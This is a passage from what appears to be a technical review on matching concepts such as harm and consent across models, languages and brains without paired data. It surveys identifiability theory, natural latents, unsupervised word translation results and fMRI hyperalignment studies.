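| Student matching logits, absolute error | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Student matching logits, squared error | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Chance on the attributes is about 0.03, so the first student lost nearly all linear access to them even though it matched the teacher's accuracy on classes. Equally accurate classifiers therefore don't always share the same concepts. However, the representations had only ten numbers, and the experiments did not include language models.

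Real models are often more alike than these theorems can explain. In synthetic tests, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations, and the follow-up suggests that the early phase of training may also contribute. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) points out that most identifiability results assume infinite data and training that reaches the best possible solution. It describes the representations of models trained without human labels as often, but not always, similar, so their similarity has to be measured.

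### Inner layers

The theorems above cover only the last layer, while researchers often look for concepts in earlier ones. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend the theory to inner layers. Suppose two trainings of the same model reach the best possible solution and the data fix the model's outputs. Suppose also that the part of the network between the inner layer and the output stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then a rigid map (a rotation, reflection or shift) relates the two inner layers up to an error of

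$$\epsilon=c\,\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. The error disappears when L is zero, but it grows quickly. With a distortion of only 10%, the square root is already 0.46.

Unpaired matching relies on distances, which a rigid map preserves, so this guarantee is the more useful one if its conditions hold. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is difficult to test. They argue that common training techniques bring networks closer to meeting it, and they measured how well a rigid map fits between pairs of trained models. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the best rigid map left an average error equal to 15% of the diameter of the representation space. Whether that error is small enough depends on how close the target concept is to the nearest concept it could be mistaken for.

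*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, from October 2026, applies near-identifiability to how much each token influences a model's predictions. It assumes that the model responds smoothly to small changes, that each prediction depends on the token just before it, and that influence fades with distance. If two such models' logits also stay close when any single input position changes slightly, tokens must have similar influence in both. This would help compare which words two models rely on, but not find a concept that the words express.

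### A shared space does not mark the target concept

Even exact linear identifiability does not determine which direction represents a chosen concept, such as harm. We can multiply all of a model's representations by any invertible matrix A, and its token vectors by $A^{-\top}$, without changing any predictions. For any two directions, some such matrix maps one to the other, so the coordinates alone cannot determine which direction represents harm. Directions do differ in which tokens they make more likely, and changing coordinates preserves those differences. But someone still has to supply a concept label by deciding which pattern of tokens corresponds to harm.

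Linear maps also don't always preserve distances. In model A of the earlier example, graphite at (1, 1) is 4 from diamond and 3 from water, so it is closer to water. If we divide the second coordinate of every representation by 4 and multiply the second coordinate of every token vector by 4, the predictions stay the same. But graphite is now 1 from diamond and still 3 from water, so it is closer to diamond. A method that compares distances would find different structures in two models that behave identically.

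Whitening, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, reduces this ambiguity to a rotation. Nelson and colleagues then apply independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Under its assumptions, this removes the rotation and leaves only the order and signs of the components undecided. With 1,000 components, there would still be 1,000 candidates for the concept of harm, each with two possible signs. Harm might not even be a component, since it rarely varies independently of things like violence, illness and anger.

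The paper distinguishes representations that are consistent across training runs from those that are also correct, meaning they recover the factors that generated the data. Proving correctness requires further assumptions about how the data arose. The paper's proof requires that the true factors be independent and that the process turning them into data barely distort distances. These assumptions are plausible for the position of a white square in an image but much less plausible for the moral features of a conversation.

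### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes a more general approach that does not depend on neural networks or coordinates. Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents (unobserved variables). *Natural Latents* asks when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's.

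The answer depends on two properties:

- A latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if they are independent once we know the latent. It accounts for everything they have in common.
- A latent is redundant if $X_1$ alone is enough to determine it, and so is $X_2$ alone.

A natural latent has both properties. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one chunk by examining another well-separated chunk.

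The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Anything we can read off both $X_1$ and $X_2$ is something they share, and a mediator contains everything they share. So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates, hers is a function of his.

The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent mediates and she wants the guarantee to hold for every mediator Bob might use. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$, so it is redundant and therefore natural.

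Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes the median result (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly, since the two batches are independent once we know it. The median is almost redundant. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both batches will almost certainly have a majority of heads. The two medians often differ only when the coin is nearly fair. A batch locates the bias to within about 0.03, so this affects biases between roughly 0.47 and 0.53, or 6% of the possibilities. In that range, the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about the first batch's median, as much as a fair coin toss. That suggests 0.06 bits on average, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem,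 someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the median.

The median is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate. The median is heads whether the first batch contains 600 heads or 900, but we should expect far more heads in the second batch if the first contains 900. The bias is a natural latent only approximately, because a batch does not reveal its exact value. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate, and their theorems still hold with small errors in mediation and redundancy. But they assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observables.

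The guarantee is also only that Alice's concept is some function of Bob's latent. Bob need not represent the concept separately. For example, his latent could be a complete record of the first 1,000 tosses, and Alice's concept would still be a function of it. Someone still has to find that function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that working out which words refer to which natural latents remains hard.

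### Could harm or consent qualify?

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss value-relevant concepts, so the case for or against harm and consent rests on argument rather than proof.

An X-ray of a broken wrist and the patient's account of the accident may each be enough to tell that the patient was hurt, so harm could be redundant in obvious cases like this. Harm does not mediate between them, because they also share information about which wrist broke and how badly. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the central theorem requires mediation only of Bob's latent. A redundant concept is a function of that latent even if the concept itself does not mediate, as with the median. But we lose uniqueness. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, while many different variables can be merely redundant. "Was hurt", "needs a cast" and "will probably complain" might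 all be readable from both the X-ray and the account.

Redundancy itself fails in less obvious cases. Recall Treatment 2, which kills 20% of patients and, on the counterfactual account, harms only the half of them who would have recovered untreated. When a patient dies, we cannot tell which half they were in. Our uncertainty about whether the treatment harms a given patient is 0.47 bits before we know the outcome and averages 0.2 bits afterwards. A second record of the same death would not reduce it, because the missing information is about what would have happened without treatment. The remaining 0.2 bits is more than three times the 0.058 bits in the coin example.

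A signed form and a recording of the conversation can each determine that someone appeared to consent. If the person signed under a threat that neither record captures, neither determines whether they actually consented, so a search for natural latents over such records would favor the appearance of consent over consent itself. Other observables, such as what the person says years later in safety, might help, but choosing them well already takes some understanding of consent.

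### Carrying a goal from one ontology to another

De Blanc starts from the same difficulty, but he wants to translate a goal rather than prove that a translation exists. In one of his examples, a machine is meant to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the machine then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Natural latents might help here, since temperature should carry over if the new model makes the same predictions as the old one about separate chunks of gas.

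De Blanc's method works with finite-state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. Each action leads from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensor readings. He looks for a map φ that gives every new state a probability distribution over the old states, and a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other. To test the maps, he translates a state into the other model, applies an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the original model's direct prediction. He chooses the maps that minimize the sum of the KL divergences for all actions and sensor readings. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns to them.

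In de Blanc's test, a machine models its world as a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five positions. It can move left or right and can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The search for a map between the two models found several local optima, and de Blanc kept the best map from ten runs. That map sends the right end to the right end, so the goal survives. It splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two old interior positions. If the goal had been to stand on the second position from the left, the new second position would have a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. The value for the middle position isn't obviously wrong, but the original goal doesn't determine whether it is right.

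De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it becomes impractical for large models. It also relies on anchors that an unpaired search would not have, because both models use the same actions and sensor readings. Without these anchors, the corridor's mirror image would fit equally well, and the machine might go to the left end.

### When translation without parallel text can succeed

De Blanc compares two complete models, but often we have only examples of what one system produces. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) studies that problem for whale communication. It defines a correct translation as one that an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both whale communication and English, would give. If English had no suitable word, she might say "something about echolocation".

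The translator uses a prior, a broad estimate of how plausible any English text would be as a translation, and chooses the translation rule that makes the translated texts most plausible overall. It needs this prior because it cannot rely on English text having the same topics as whale communication. English text discusses smartphones, for example, and whales don't. An ordinary language model already contains some of the necessary knowledge. GPT-3, for example, assigned a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times the probability of a calf nursing from its father.

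A small example in Welsh shows how this can work. Suppose we have three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and we know from English that sharks eat sharks and salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat small crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* appears in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, which fits sharks because they are the only animals here that eat their own kind. This irregularity lets us identify the first animal, and then *eog* must be salmon and *bennog* herring.

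The theory's first model of language generalizes this example. English describes random facts about n things, with d facts per thing on average, and the other language describes r of those things. The agreement between the two sets of facts, α, runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m sentences and 99% probability, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d}+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{m}}.$$

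More text reduces only the second term. The first depends on how much the languages have in common and how much they express about each thing. If agreement falls by half, the languages need four times as many facts per thing to keep that term the same. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that more complex languages need less common ground. Their simulations with nine source things and ten target things were consistent with this.

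Their second model gives language no internal structure. Some share α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages, like "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translation rule will sooner or later turn a real text into nonsense, which rules it out. If a rule gets a fraction e of texts wrong, each text exposes it with a probability of about αe, so it survives m texts with a probability of about $e^{-\alpha e m}$. For all the bad rules among |Θ| candidates to fail, e must be above roughly

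$$\frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha m}.$$

The actual theorem has this form, except that m is capped at the number of texts in the language. Simple translation rules help because there are fewer of them to rule out.

These results are encouraging for unpaired matching in general, and they explain why a rich conceptual structure should make it easier, but they depend on strong assumptions. The correct translator must be among the candidates and must lose no information, so the main theorems do not cover a concept that one side lacks. The theorems also assume that the most plausible translator is found, which can be computationally infeasible. Finally, the facts in the first model are random, which makes symmetries rare, whereas human concepts include many near-opposites with similar relations to everything else.

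The error is an average over all texts, so a low error doesn't guarantee that a translator gets any single concept right. If one sentence in a thousand mentions consent, a translator could get consent wrong every time and still have an error of 0.1%.

### Quine's linguist

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that there is a correct translation to find. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued that many incompatible translations may fit all the evidence. Yancey (2000), in *Indeterminacy and Translatability*, retells Quine's story of a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist tries the word the next time a rabbit appears, and the speakers agree. After many trials, the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But the speakers would have agreed on the same occasions if it meant "undetached rabbit parts" or "a series of rabbit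 stages". The evidence constrains translation even less for sentences about things that nobody can point to. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares this linguist to engineers who try to understand what a machine's terms refer to.

The linguist can point at an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer can separate rabbits from rabbit parts only if the linguist already knows which expression means "the same as". If the expression used means "belongs together with", the speakers' answers also fit rabbit parts. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) describes a formal parallel, a family of programming languages in which the meaning of "equals" depends on a hidden number. A learner that can only check whether expressions are equal cannot work out in finite time which meaning is in use, although the task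 is easy for anyone who knows the number.

The philosopher Jerrold Katz replied that real translators have better evidence, since they can ask bilingual speakers whether two expressions mean the same thing. Yancey objects that this does not help with a community whose language no human could master. A language model answers questions in English, but its answers may not reflect what it represents internally.

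A stronger reply is that learners have already narrowed down the possible meanings of a word before they hear it used. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would otherwise be impossible. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that mutual understanding should rest on a shared conceptual structure rather than on the use of language alone. Researchers can inspect a neural network's representations and compare their structure with that of human concepts, whereas Quine's linguist could observe only behavior.

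This reply is a strong defense of matching by structure, but it has a limit. If we reinterpret every animal word as referring to that animal's parts, rabbit parts are related to hare parts just as rabbits are to hares, so we cannot detect the change by comparing structure. The reinterpretation is harder to sustain if the system also has separate representations of rabbit parts, since these would need a new meaning too. Quine's argument therefore shows that structure can determine meanings only up to changes that leave all of the structure intact, which does not mean that matching must fail.

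Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, a ban on injuring rabbits and a ban on injuring undetached rabbit parts forbid the same acts. But a machine meant to keep as many gavagai alive as possible would behave differently if it counted rabbit stages instead of rabbits, because one long-lived rabbit can have more stages than two short-lived ones.

Telling "harmful" apart from "what people would call harmful" is a more ordinary problem, because the two differ in observable cases, such as a slow poisoning that nobody has noticed yet. Evidence can separate them if someone finds such cases and labels them correctly.

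## Experiments on human languages

Researchers who match two languages without known word pairs have only a body of text in each, whereas Quine's linguist could also see the rabbit. They have worked on this problem longer than on any other kind of unpaired matching. In *Identifying Word Translations in Non-Parallel Texts* (1995), Rapp suggested that a program could find translations even in unrelated texts, because words that often occur together in one language should have translations that often occur together in the other. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that word vectors have similar structures even in languages as different as English and Vietnamese, and they translated between languages with a linear map fitted to 5,000 known word pairs. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues translated words without using any known pairs.

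### From a text to a score

A word's vector comes from the words around it. The skip-gram algorithm, which most of these experiments use, starts with random vectors and goes through a text one word at a time. It adjusts each word's vector to predict the words nearby and to reject words drawn at random. Words that occur in similar surroundings, such as *cat* and *dog*, end up with similar vectors. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that this amounts to compressing a large table with a row for each word w and a column for each neighboring word c. Each entry in the table is

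$$\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which measures how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance.

Conneau and colleagues represented the 200,000 most frequent words in each language as vectors of 300 numbers, learned from that language's Wikipedia. They used adversarial training to find a rough rotation from one language's vectors to the other's. They then took frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbors as provisional translation pairs and refitted the rotation to those pairs.

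To score the result, they took 1,500 words from a dictionary, rotated each word's vector into the other language, and picked the best match there. Accuracy is the share of words whose best match is one of the dictionary's translations. A random guess would be right about once in 200,000 tries, so even 30% accuracy means the method has found a great deal of shared structure.

| From English to | No pairs | 5,000-word dictionary |
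|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

For the three closest languages, matching without given word pairs did slightly better than matching with a dictionary. The comparison was a little uneven, because the dictionary method fitted its rotation once, while the other method could refit it to many more word pairs it had found itself.

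Conneau and colleagues also needed a way to choose among training runs without looking at the dictionary. They used the average similarity between the 10,000 most frequent words and their supposed translations, which correlated well with accuracy.

English–Italian accuracy was 66.2% with vectors from Wikipedia and 45.1% with vectors from general web pages. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the choice of text and suspect that words co-occur in similar ways in different Wikipedias. That seems likely, since the Wikipedias cover many of the same topics, which gave the method roughly matching texts even though it had no word pairs.

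### What happens when the two sides differ more

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the same method with different languages, texts and algorithms for producing the vectors. They compared it with a simpler alternative, which treats words spelled the same in both languages as known pairs.

| Languages | No pairs | Same spelling as pairs | Difference in structure |
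|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% | 7.33 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% | 6.61 |

Accuracy for Finnish was still zero with a collection of 1.7 billion words, so a shortage of text does not explain the result. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that Finnish word forms are the cause. Finnish has more than ten grammatical cases, so one English word corresponds to many Finnish ones. For example, *talo* is "house" and *talossa* is "in the house". Estonian works in much the same way, which may be why matching succeeded between Finnish and Estonian. However, in about one run in ten, Greek, Finnish and Estonian did as well as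 Turkish.

The kind of text mattered even for English and Spanish. Søgaard and colleagues learned vectors from parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences from each. Matching worked when both languages used the same kind of text, but accuracy was close to zero when the kinds differed, for example when one language had parliamentary proceedings and the other had medical documents.

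The third change, using a different training algorithm for each language, looks the most worrying for anyone who wants to match arbitrary models. CBOW is similar to skip-gram but predicts a word from its neighbors instead of the neighbors from the word. With skip-gram vectors for English and CBOW vectors for Spanish, accuracy fell from 81.9% to zero, even though the Spanish CBOW vectors agreed with people's similarity ratings about as well as the skip-gram ones did. The search may be partly responsible, since a better starting point was enough to match vectors from two training algorithms in the English-only test by Grave and colleagues.

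### A bad start or a bad fit

VecMap, a later method, makes its first guess more carefully. For each word, it sorts the word's similarities to the other words in its own language, then pairs words across the two languages whose sorted lists look alike. It then alternates between refitting the map and choosing new pairs. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, regarded VecMap as the most robust method available and tested it on 15 languages in every direction, for 210 combinations. It failed on 87 of them, where failure meant that all five runs scored near zero. It failed on every combination that included Korean or Thai.

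In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) tested which half of VecMap caused its failures by replacing its first guess with a small human-made dictionary and leaving the rest unchanged. In the table, the number in brackets is roughly how many known pairs VecMap needed to reach its best accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of their own method, which uses no known pairs.

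| Direction | VecMap, no pairs | VecMap, known pairs | Li and colleagues, no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.1% | 37.1% (150) | 37.3% |
| Chinese to English | 0% | 35.2% (74) | 35.3% |
| English to Japanese | 1.0% | 49.0% (74) | 48.9% |
| Japanese to English | 32.7% | 33.4% (97) | 33.1% |
| English to Vietnamese | 0.7% | 47.1% (137) | 47.6% |
| Vietnamese to English | 0.7% | 57.8% (110) | 55.5% |
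| English to Thai | 0% | 24.2% (147) | 21.6% |
| Thai to English | 0.1% | 17.8% (154) | 13.6% |

Li and colleagues give English–Japanese as an example of 0% accuracy, but their results show that this is roughly true in only one direction. Both directions used the same two sets of vectors, so the failure in one must have come from the search getting stuck, not from a lack of shared geometry.

To remedy this, Li and colleagues changed the vectors before starting the search. In the Japanese vectors, a single direction accounted for 97% of the variation, compared with 5.6% in Spanish. The Japanese vectors therefore pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Removing the dominant direction lowered that average to 0.03. Li and colleagues also compressed each vector to 50 numbers and matched the compressed vectors. They then repeated the matching with 100, 200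 and 300 numbers, starting each time from the previous stage's translations. From English to Vietnamese, accuracy at the four stages was 0.1%, 0.9%, 2.6% and 47.6%. The early translations were nearly all wrong but evidently close enough to help the later stages.

After this change, matching without known pairs came within about four percentage points of matching with them in all eight directions. So the starting guess was the main problem for these languages, and researchers have largely solved it. But even with known pairs, VecMap translated only 24% of English words into Thai correctly, and a better starting guess won't raise that figure much. The cause may be that the two sets of vectors differ in shape, or that the Thai vectors are poor.

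### Distance between languages and loss of shared geometry

No two languages have exactly the same structure. Søgaard and colleagues linked each of the ten most frequent English nouns to its nearest neighbor among the ten, then did the same for the German translations. The two patterns of links differed. In a similar test with Spanish, the patterns agreed in one of ten samples of nouns.

Since exact agreement is too much to ask, they introduced a measure of degree. One can summarize a network of links by a list of numbers, the eigenvalues of its Laplacian (a matrix that records how many links each word has and which words they lead to). The measure adds up the squared differences between the largest eigenvalues of the two languages:

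$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\lambda_i-\lambda'_i)^2$$

This measure of difference is zero for identical networks, and the last column of the earlier table gives its values. Across those eight language pairs, larger differences went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.89). Eight pairs is a small sample, however, and the calculation compared words with their dictionary translations, so someone without a dictionary could not have used it to predict whether matching would work.

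Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, used a measure that needs no translations, the Gromov-Hausdorff distance. It is the distance from the worst-placed word to its nearest neighbor in the other language after the best possible rotation. Calculating it exactly is not feasible, so they computed a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words of each language. The bound was 0.17 for English and French and 0.18 for Russian and Ukrainian, but 0.44 for English and Russian, 0.50 for English and Hindi, and 0.92 for English and Korean. Languages with a recent common ancestor tend to have vectors of similar shape.

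The correlation between this distance and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.87 for the method of Conneau and colleagues, which uses no word pairs, and 0.74 for a method that learns from a dictionary. Losing shared geometry therefore lowers accuracy with or without pairs, but the effect seems larger without them. From English to Korean, accuracy was 5.1% without pairs and 37.5% with a dictionary.

A distance computed from unpaired data isn't reliable enough to supply the advance check that Schnaus and colleagues found missing. Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty (2020), in *LNMAP*, report a distance of 0.49 for both English–Malay and English–Bengali, but the same unpaired method translated 54% of words from English to Malay and none from English to Bengali. It translated 32% from English to Estonian, even though the distance was larger, at 0.68.

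Researchers have also tried to prevent the loss. *IsoVec* (Marchisio, Verma and colleagues, 2022) added a term to skip-gram's training objective that rewards vectors for having the same geometry as a fixed set of English ones. Without known pairs, accuracy rose from 13.2% to 14.2% for Bengali and from 12.6% to 14.0% for Ukrainian. The gains are modest, and the method requires control over training, which someone inspecting an existing model doesn't have.

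### What a few known pairs add

Vulić and colleagues gave VecMap's refinement a seed dictionary of 500 or 1,000 word pairs and changed nothing else of importance. With these pairs, it no longer failed on any of the 210 combinations, and it scored higher on every one than it had without them. They scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word 1 point if the correct translation comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. From Indonesian to Thai, the average was 0.000 without pairs, 0.188 with 500 and 0.226 with 1,000. A seed dictionary also made matching work between different kinds of text where it had otherwise failed.

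The advantage holds when the methods are otherwise the same, but a method without pairs can still do better than a different method that uses them. The 54% for Malay, which used no pairs, was better than any result Mohiuddin and colleagues got for Malay with 1,000 pairs.

When few translation pairs are known, a method also needs to use the structure of the unpaired words. Patra and colleagues tested several methods with only 50 pairs. A method that learns mainly from the pairs translated 0.1% of words correctly from English to Spanish, because 50 pairs can fix a rotation in at most 50 of its 300 dimensions. Their own method, which combines the pairs with adversarial matching of all the other words, reached 82.1%. Increasing the number of pairs to 5,000 raised its accuracy only to 82.4% for these close languages, but from 32.6% to 42.5% for English to Chinese.

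The value of even a few pairs makes the failures less alarming for work on neural networks, where anchors are easy to get.

### Which words go wrong

For finding a concept such as harm, which words the method gets wrong matters more than its average accuracy. In Søgaard and colleagues' English–Spanish results, accuracy was 86% for adjectives, 81% for nouns and 66% for verbs. Accuracy was also lowest for verbs in Hungarian. This is a mild concern for concepts such as harming, consenting and lying. Neither this breakdown nor the error analysis by Patra and colleagues looks at abstract or evaluative words as a group, so neither shows whether words like *honest* are harder to match than words like *wooden*.

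Many errors are near misses. Translating from English to Russian, the unpaired method turned "aunt" into "grandmother", "Uruguay" into "Argentina" and "comedian" into "actor". Patra and colleagues reproduced the problem with artificial data in which large clusters of points contained smaller ones. Unpaired matching always lined up the large clusters but matched the small ones correctly only about half the time. Patra and colleagues suggest placing a few known pairs inside the small clusters.

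Other errors reverse the meaning. A method that had some known word pairs to learn from translated "mature" as the French word for "young" and "afraid" as the Italian word for "happy". Patra and colleagues attribute these errors to the vectors, because words with opposite meanings occur in very similar contexts. People are afraid or happy about the same events and say so in the same sentence patterns, so the two words get similar vectors. The same must be true to some degree of *harmful* and *harmless*. These experiments used one fixed vector per word, whereas a language model's representation of a word depends on the rest of the sentence, which may separate opposites better.

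### Language models that learned a single language

Most large language models learn many languages together, which makes it hard to tell whether their shared structure comes from the languages or from the joint training. The Goldfish models avoid this problem because each is a small model trained on one language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, August 2026) compared nine of them, including those for English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. At most 0.1% of the lines sampled from the eight non-English models' training texts were in English.

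They first gave each model translations of the same sentences and measured agreement by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two systems' similarity matrices match across paired items. The average over 36 language pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the translations. For individual words in those sentences, the average was 0.38, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. The word-level score probably better indicates how well a single concept would match. Agreement rose with the amount of training text and fell as the languages' grammars differed more (rank correlation −0.64). Five larger models from different research groups, with about a billion parameters each, averaged 0.71.

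Zhou and colleagues next fitted rotations between the models. After a rotation, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 88.7% of the time. A more flexible linear map reduced the fitting error but found the correct sentence less often, 81.4% of the time, probably because it distorted the angles between sentences.

The last experiment tested whether one model could use representations rotated from another. The researchers gave the English model "The capital of France is", copied its representation of "France", and rotated the copy. They then put it in place of another country's representation while the German model read the corresponding German sentence. They counted the replacement as a success if it made the German model assign a higher probability to Paris. It succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself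 and about 50% for random replacements. Across five languages, the rotated copies succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the prediction, but a higher probability for Paris does not mean that Paris became the model's answer. They also chose the layer at which the replacement began partly by how well it worked. The result is still impressive, because they had fitted the rotation to whole sentences and did not adjust it for country names.

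All of these rotations came from known pairs, about 4,000 translated sentences for each pair of languages. Zhou and colleagues did not test any method that works without known pairs, which they list as a limitation. Their results show that a good rotation exists between models that learned different languages separately. Someone could test whether an unpaired search would find it by running GeoWarP or *mini-vec2vec* on the same models with different sentences in each language.

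## Experiments on brains and human similarity judgments

Zhou and colleagues left open whether an unpaired search could find the rotation between two systems that learned separately. Neuroscientists have tried such a search between human brains. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, so a person's response to a photograph is recorded as a list of tens of thousands of numbers. Two people's lists don't match entry by entry, because brains differ in shape and in the fine layout of their functions, and voxels in the same place can serve different functions in different people.

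### Matching brains that saw the same things

The usual solution, hyperalignment, is to show everyone the same film and pair their responses to each moment. In *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, participants watched the nature documentary *Life*. The method uses Procrustes to rotate a second person's responses to fit the first person's as closely as possible at every time point. It averages the two, fits a third person to that average, and continues until everyone is included. A second round then fits each person to the group's average. Films supply many pairs. In *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* (2026), about an hour of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* gave 3,420 scans per person, and the researchers applied the resulting transformations to data from a separate experiment.

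*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports that brains aligned in this way share dimensions across nearly four orders of magnitude, so they agree on more than the few dimensions along which responses vary most. That is encouraging for matching fine distinctions. But people can represent the same picture differently. Borovska and de Haas (2024), in *Individual gaze shapes diverging neural representations*, found that differences in where two people looked predicted differences in their early visual cortex, while differences in what kinds of thing drew their gaze predicted differences in a later area, the inferior temporal cortex.

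The shared stimuli used for alignment don't have to show the distinction of interest. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* describes an experiment in which researchers aligned people's brain responses using only black-and-white patterns at different places in the visual field, then showed them red, green and yellow rings. Each color produced a similar neural signature across people, according to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*.

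A related method looks for matching places on the cortex. Thual, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning individual brains with Fused Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein*, used recordings of 12 people who had all done the same tasks, so the tasks were paired and the locations were not. The method minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\|F_i-F'_j\|^2P_{ij}+\alpha\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ik}-D'_{jl})^2P_{ij}P_{kl}$$

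plus a penalty for leaving tissue unmatched. $F_i$ lists how location i responds to each task, D holds distances along the cortex, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight on matching i with j. The left-hand sum favors locations that respond alike, and the right-hand sum is the Gromov-Wasserstein cost. With α at 0.5, the average correlation between two people's responses to new tasks rose from 0.258 to 0.356. With α at 0, the method matched some locations that were up to 100 millimeters apart, which is anatomically implausible.

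Because the penalty is soft, a region can go partly unmatched if the other brain has nothing like it. This would help in a search for concepts, since a model may lack the target concept. However, Thual and colleagues saw no strong gain over a version that forces everything to match, probably because they had so few participants.

### Eight people who saw different photographs

Shared stimuli are often unavailable, as *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* (2025) points out. Without them, matching has to rely on different people's responses having similar geometry. *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another* (2024) makes this assumption, and in May 2026 Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested it on the Natural Scenes Dataset. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) describes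 the dataset, in which eight people in a high-resolution scanner each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph, and reported which ones they had seen before.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues fitted everything on photographs each seen by only one of the eight participants, and kept 515 photographs that all eight had seen three times for testing only.

They first cleaned up each person's responses separately. An encoder gives more weight to voxels that respond consistently when a photograph reappears, then compresses about 85,000 voxels to 128 numbers. Training pulls a person's responses to the same photograph together and pushes responses to different photographs apart. The method therefore needs paired responses from the same person, but no pairs across people. Before the cleaning, a person's response to one viewing of a photograph could be correctly matched to their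 response to another viewing, among 515 candidates, 7% of the time. Afterwards, it could be matched 82% of the time.

The researchers then used Dar's procedure, which matches cluster centers first, to look for a rotation between each pair of people. To test a rotation, they applied it to one person's response to a test photograph and ranked the other person's 515 responses by similarity to the result. A perfect rotation would always rank the response to the same photograph first, and guessing would give an average rank of 258.

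| Method | Shared photographs used for fitting | Mean rank | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment, uncleaned responses | none | 189 | 0.007 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, uncleaned responses | none | 166 | 0.011 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, cleaned responses | none | 81 | 0.465 |
| Vision model as go-between | none | 5.54 | 0.480 |
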